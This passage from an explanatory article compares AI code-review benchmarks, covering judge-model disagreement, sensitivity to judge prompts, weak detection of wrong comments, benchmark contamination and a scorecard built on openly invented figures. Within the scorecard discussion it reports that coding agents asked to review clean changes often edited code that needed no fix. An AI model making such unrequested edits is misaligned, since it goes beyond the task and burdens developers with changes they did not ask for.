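CR-Bench-v2 uses a model to judge which comments are useful, and its three judge models gave very different ratings to the same comments. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's one-pass comments useful, compared with 74.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their results were much closer on whether the comments had found the known bugs, with rates between 21.3% and 25.9%. A judge can compare a comment with a written description of a bug, but whether other comments are worth making is a matter of opinion.

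The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the ratings. With three versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4 rated 99.1%, 94.3% and 35.4% of GPT-5.2's one-pass comments as useful. The lowest figure came from the prompt meant to be lenient.

A conflict between two versions of the benchmark may have the same cause. In the March version, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), Reflexion lowered GPT-5.2's usefulness rate from 83.6% to 66.1%. In the November version, with the same judge model, it raised the rate from 81.7% to 89.5%. The newer prompt tells the judge to choose "noise" only for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful, and to call the rest valid. The instructions to the reviewing model also changed, so the judge's prompt may not explain all of the reversal. The earlier conclusion that searching harder for bugs makes a review noisier did not hold in the new version.

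Three experts labelled 60 comments that GPT-5.2 had written with Reflexion, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 48% to 75%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the same label as the majority for 71.7% of the comments, so it is about as consistent with the experts as they are with one another. That is reassuring about the judge, but the experts' disagreement also means that a difference of a few points in usefulness has little meaning. The judge mostly differed from the experts by labelling comments as valid when they thought the comments had found the known bug, so the detection rates may be slightly too low.

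Agreeing with experts on typical comments is also an easier test than spotting a convincing mistake. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,199 comments, 435 of which were wrong, and let models search the project before deciding whether to trust each one. The table shows the results on the 359 comments held back for testing.

| Judge | Correct comments accepted | Wrong comments caught |
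|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Sentinel, trained for this task | 98.7% | 37.7% |

The researchers made most of the wrong comments by taking a correct comment and reversing a statement, swapping a name or moving the comment to another place in the code. Review agents make other kinds of mistakes, so these percentages may not apply to them. Still, a judge that accepts nearly everything will give any reviewer a high usefulness rate, so GPT-5.4's 99.1% seems less impressive.

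### Do benchmark results match what developers do?

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scored tools in two ways. One score is based on whether developers acted on the tools' comments in public pull requests. The other is based on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 problems. Eleven tools had both scores, and the two rankings by precision were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.69. With so few tools, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.94.

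Ranking reviewers by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, had almost no relation to how often developers acted on their comments (−0.05). Zhang and colleagues explain that code authors fix only what matters to them at the time, while experts try to list every problem. A buyer can therefore use precision on a benchmark as a rough guide to whose comments developers will act on, but an overall score such as F1 may not help predict this.

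Even the experts' list was incomplete. At least three tools raised the same concern in 41 cases that were not on the list. A tool that correctly reports such a problem gets a lower precision score. All 20 tools missed six of the listed problems. Zhang and colleagues also cite a review that found that every vendor that publishes a benchmark ranks first in it. Their own work has commercial ties too, since two of its authors work for companies whose review tools it ranks.

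Models may also have seen the answers to public benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce its fixes word for word. The 174 tasks in CR-Bench-v2 come from the same benchmark. A model that remembers a fix has a good chance of identifying the bug from memory, and Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their results.

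### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these benchmarks measures how long a person takes to read and check a comment. In c-CRAB, a coding agent reads the whole review, so Claude Code's 7.3 comments per pull request require no more human attention than Codex's 1.8. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 with Reflexion wrote about 1,600 comments on 174 pull requests, or roughly nine each. The judges assessed each comment separately and called 89.8% of them useful, but a developer who received all nine together might well disagree.

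Adding up separate labels doesn't show how one comment affects the others. If the author stops reading after the fourth comment, they miss the bug reported in the eighth, but it still counts as found in the benchmark. The usefulness rate also doesn't account for repetition, because four comments making the same valid point count as four useful comments.

The March version of CR-Bench uses a signal-to-noise ratio, useful comments divided by noise, as a stand-in for developers' trust. This is only the usefulness rate in another form, since 83.6% useful is the same as a ratio of 5.1. Trust takes weeks to build or lose, and no developer in the study used the reviewers for long enough to start trusting or ignoring them.

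Most benchmarks also stop after one review. Alenezi's comparison of earlier work lists neither c-CRAB nor SWE-Review as tracking partial repairs or bugs that come back. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) instead follows each defect through several rounds of review and revision.

### A scorecard

A team can learn more from these tests by keeping the results separate than by combining them into one score. The scorecard below uses five measures that existing benchmarks report or could easily calculate. Its numbers are invented and describe two reviewers tested on the same 50 changes. Twenty changes are clean, and the other 30 contain one known defect each: 5 serious bugs, 20 ordinary bugs and 5 spelling mistakes.

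| Measure | How to calculate it | Cautious reviewer | Broad reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted recall | Minutes at stake in the defects found ÷ minutes at stake in all known defects | 37% | 68% |
| False alarms per change | Comments that experts judge wrong ÷ changes reviewed | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Silence on clean changes | Clean changes with no comments ÷ all clean changes | 85% | 45% |
| Correct location | Defects reported on a suitable line ÷ defects found | 92% | 75% |
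| Length | Median words in all comments on one change | 45 | 210 |

**Severity-weighted recall.** Both reviewers found 12 of the 30 defects, so their plain recall is the same. The cautious one found two serious bugs, six ordinary ones and four spelling mistakes, while the broad one found four serious bugs and eight ordinary ones. With the earlier weights of 600, 60 and 2 minutes, the cautious reviewer's total is 1,568 minutes and the broad one's is 2,880. Recall also depends on the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues found that F1 was almost 28 percentage points lower on changes of 1,000 or more lines than on those of up to 50, mostly because the tools missed more problems, so a team should test on changes as large as its own.

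A comment that matches no known defect may still be correct, because the lists of known defects are incomplete. To estimate false alarms per change, a person has to read a sample of the unmatched comments, preferably without knowing which reviewer wrote them. A model judge can sort the rest if the team uses the same judge and prompt for every reviewer.

**Silence on clean changes.** *SWR-Bench* (2025) includes pull requests with no known defects and counts any comment on them as a false alarm. CR-Bench-v2 has no such cases, so it favors reviewers that always find something to say. Coding agents often edit code that needs no fix. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had agents review and fix five changes that had nothing wrong with them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Changes labeled clean need careful checking, because a benchmark would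 otherwise penalize a reviewer for finding a bug that its makers had missed. When Farrag checked disputed labels further, the estimated share of wrong rejections fell from 59.2% to 34.7%, assuming 10 in 100 programs are buggy.

The **correct location** measure should count only comments that identify the defect, since a comment can be on the right line and still be false. Some defects, such as the one involving `cancel_item`, have more than one suitable line.

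Counting all the words an automated reviewer writes on a change, rather than the words per comment, prevents it from looking concise by splitting its remarks into many short comments. The total word count is a crude substitute for reading time, which only a study with people can measure.

The choice between the two reviewers depends on how common bugs are in the team's real work. On the test set, the broad reviewer is the better choice because its extra finds are worth 1,312 minutes, while its 50 extra false alarms take 750 minutes at 15 minutes each. But 60% of the test changes contain a defect. If only 6% of the team's own changes do, with the same mix of severity, the cautious reviewer is the better choice, because the extra finds are worth only about 131 minutes per 50 changes while the false alarms take about as much time as before.

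A team can build such a test from its own history by tracing past bug fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs, as CR-Bench-v2 does, and adding changes that have run for a long time without trouble. If the code is private, the models are much less likely to have been trained on the fixes. The shop could include the refund pull request to see which candidates detect that the money is sent before the record is saved.
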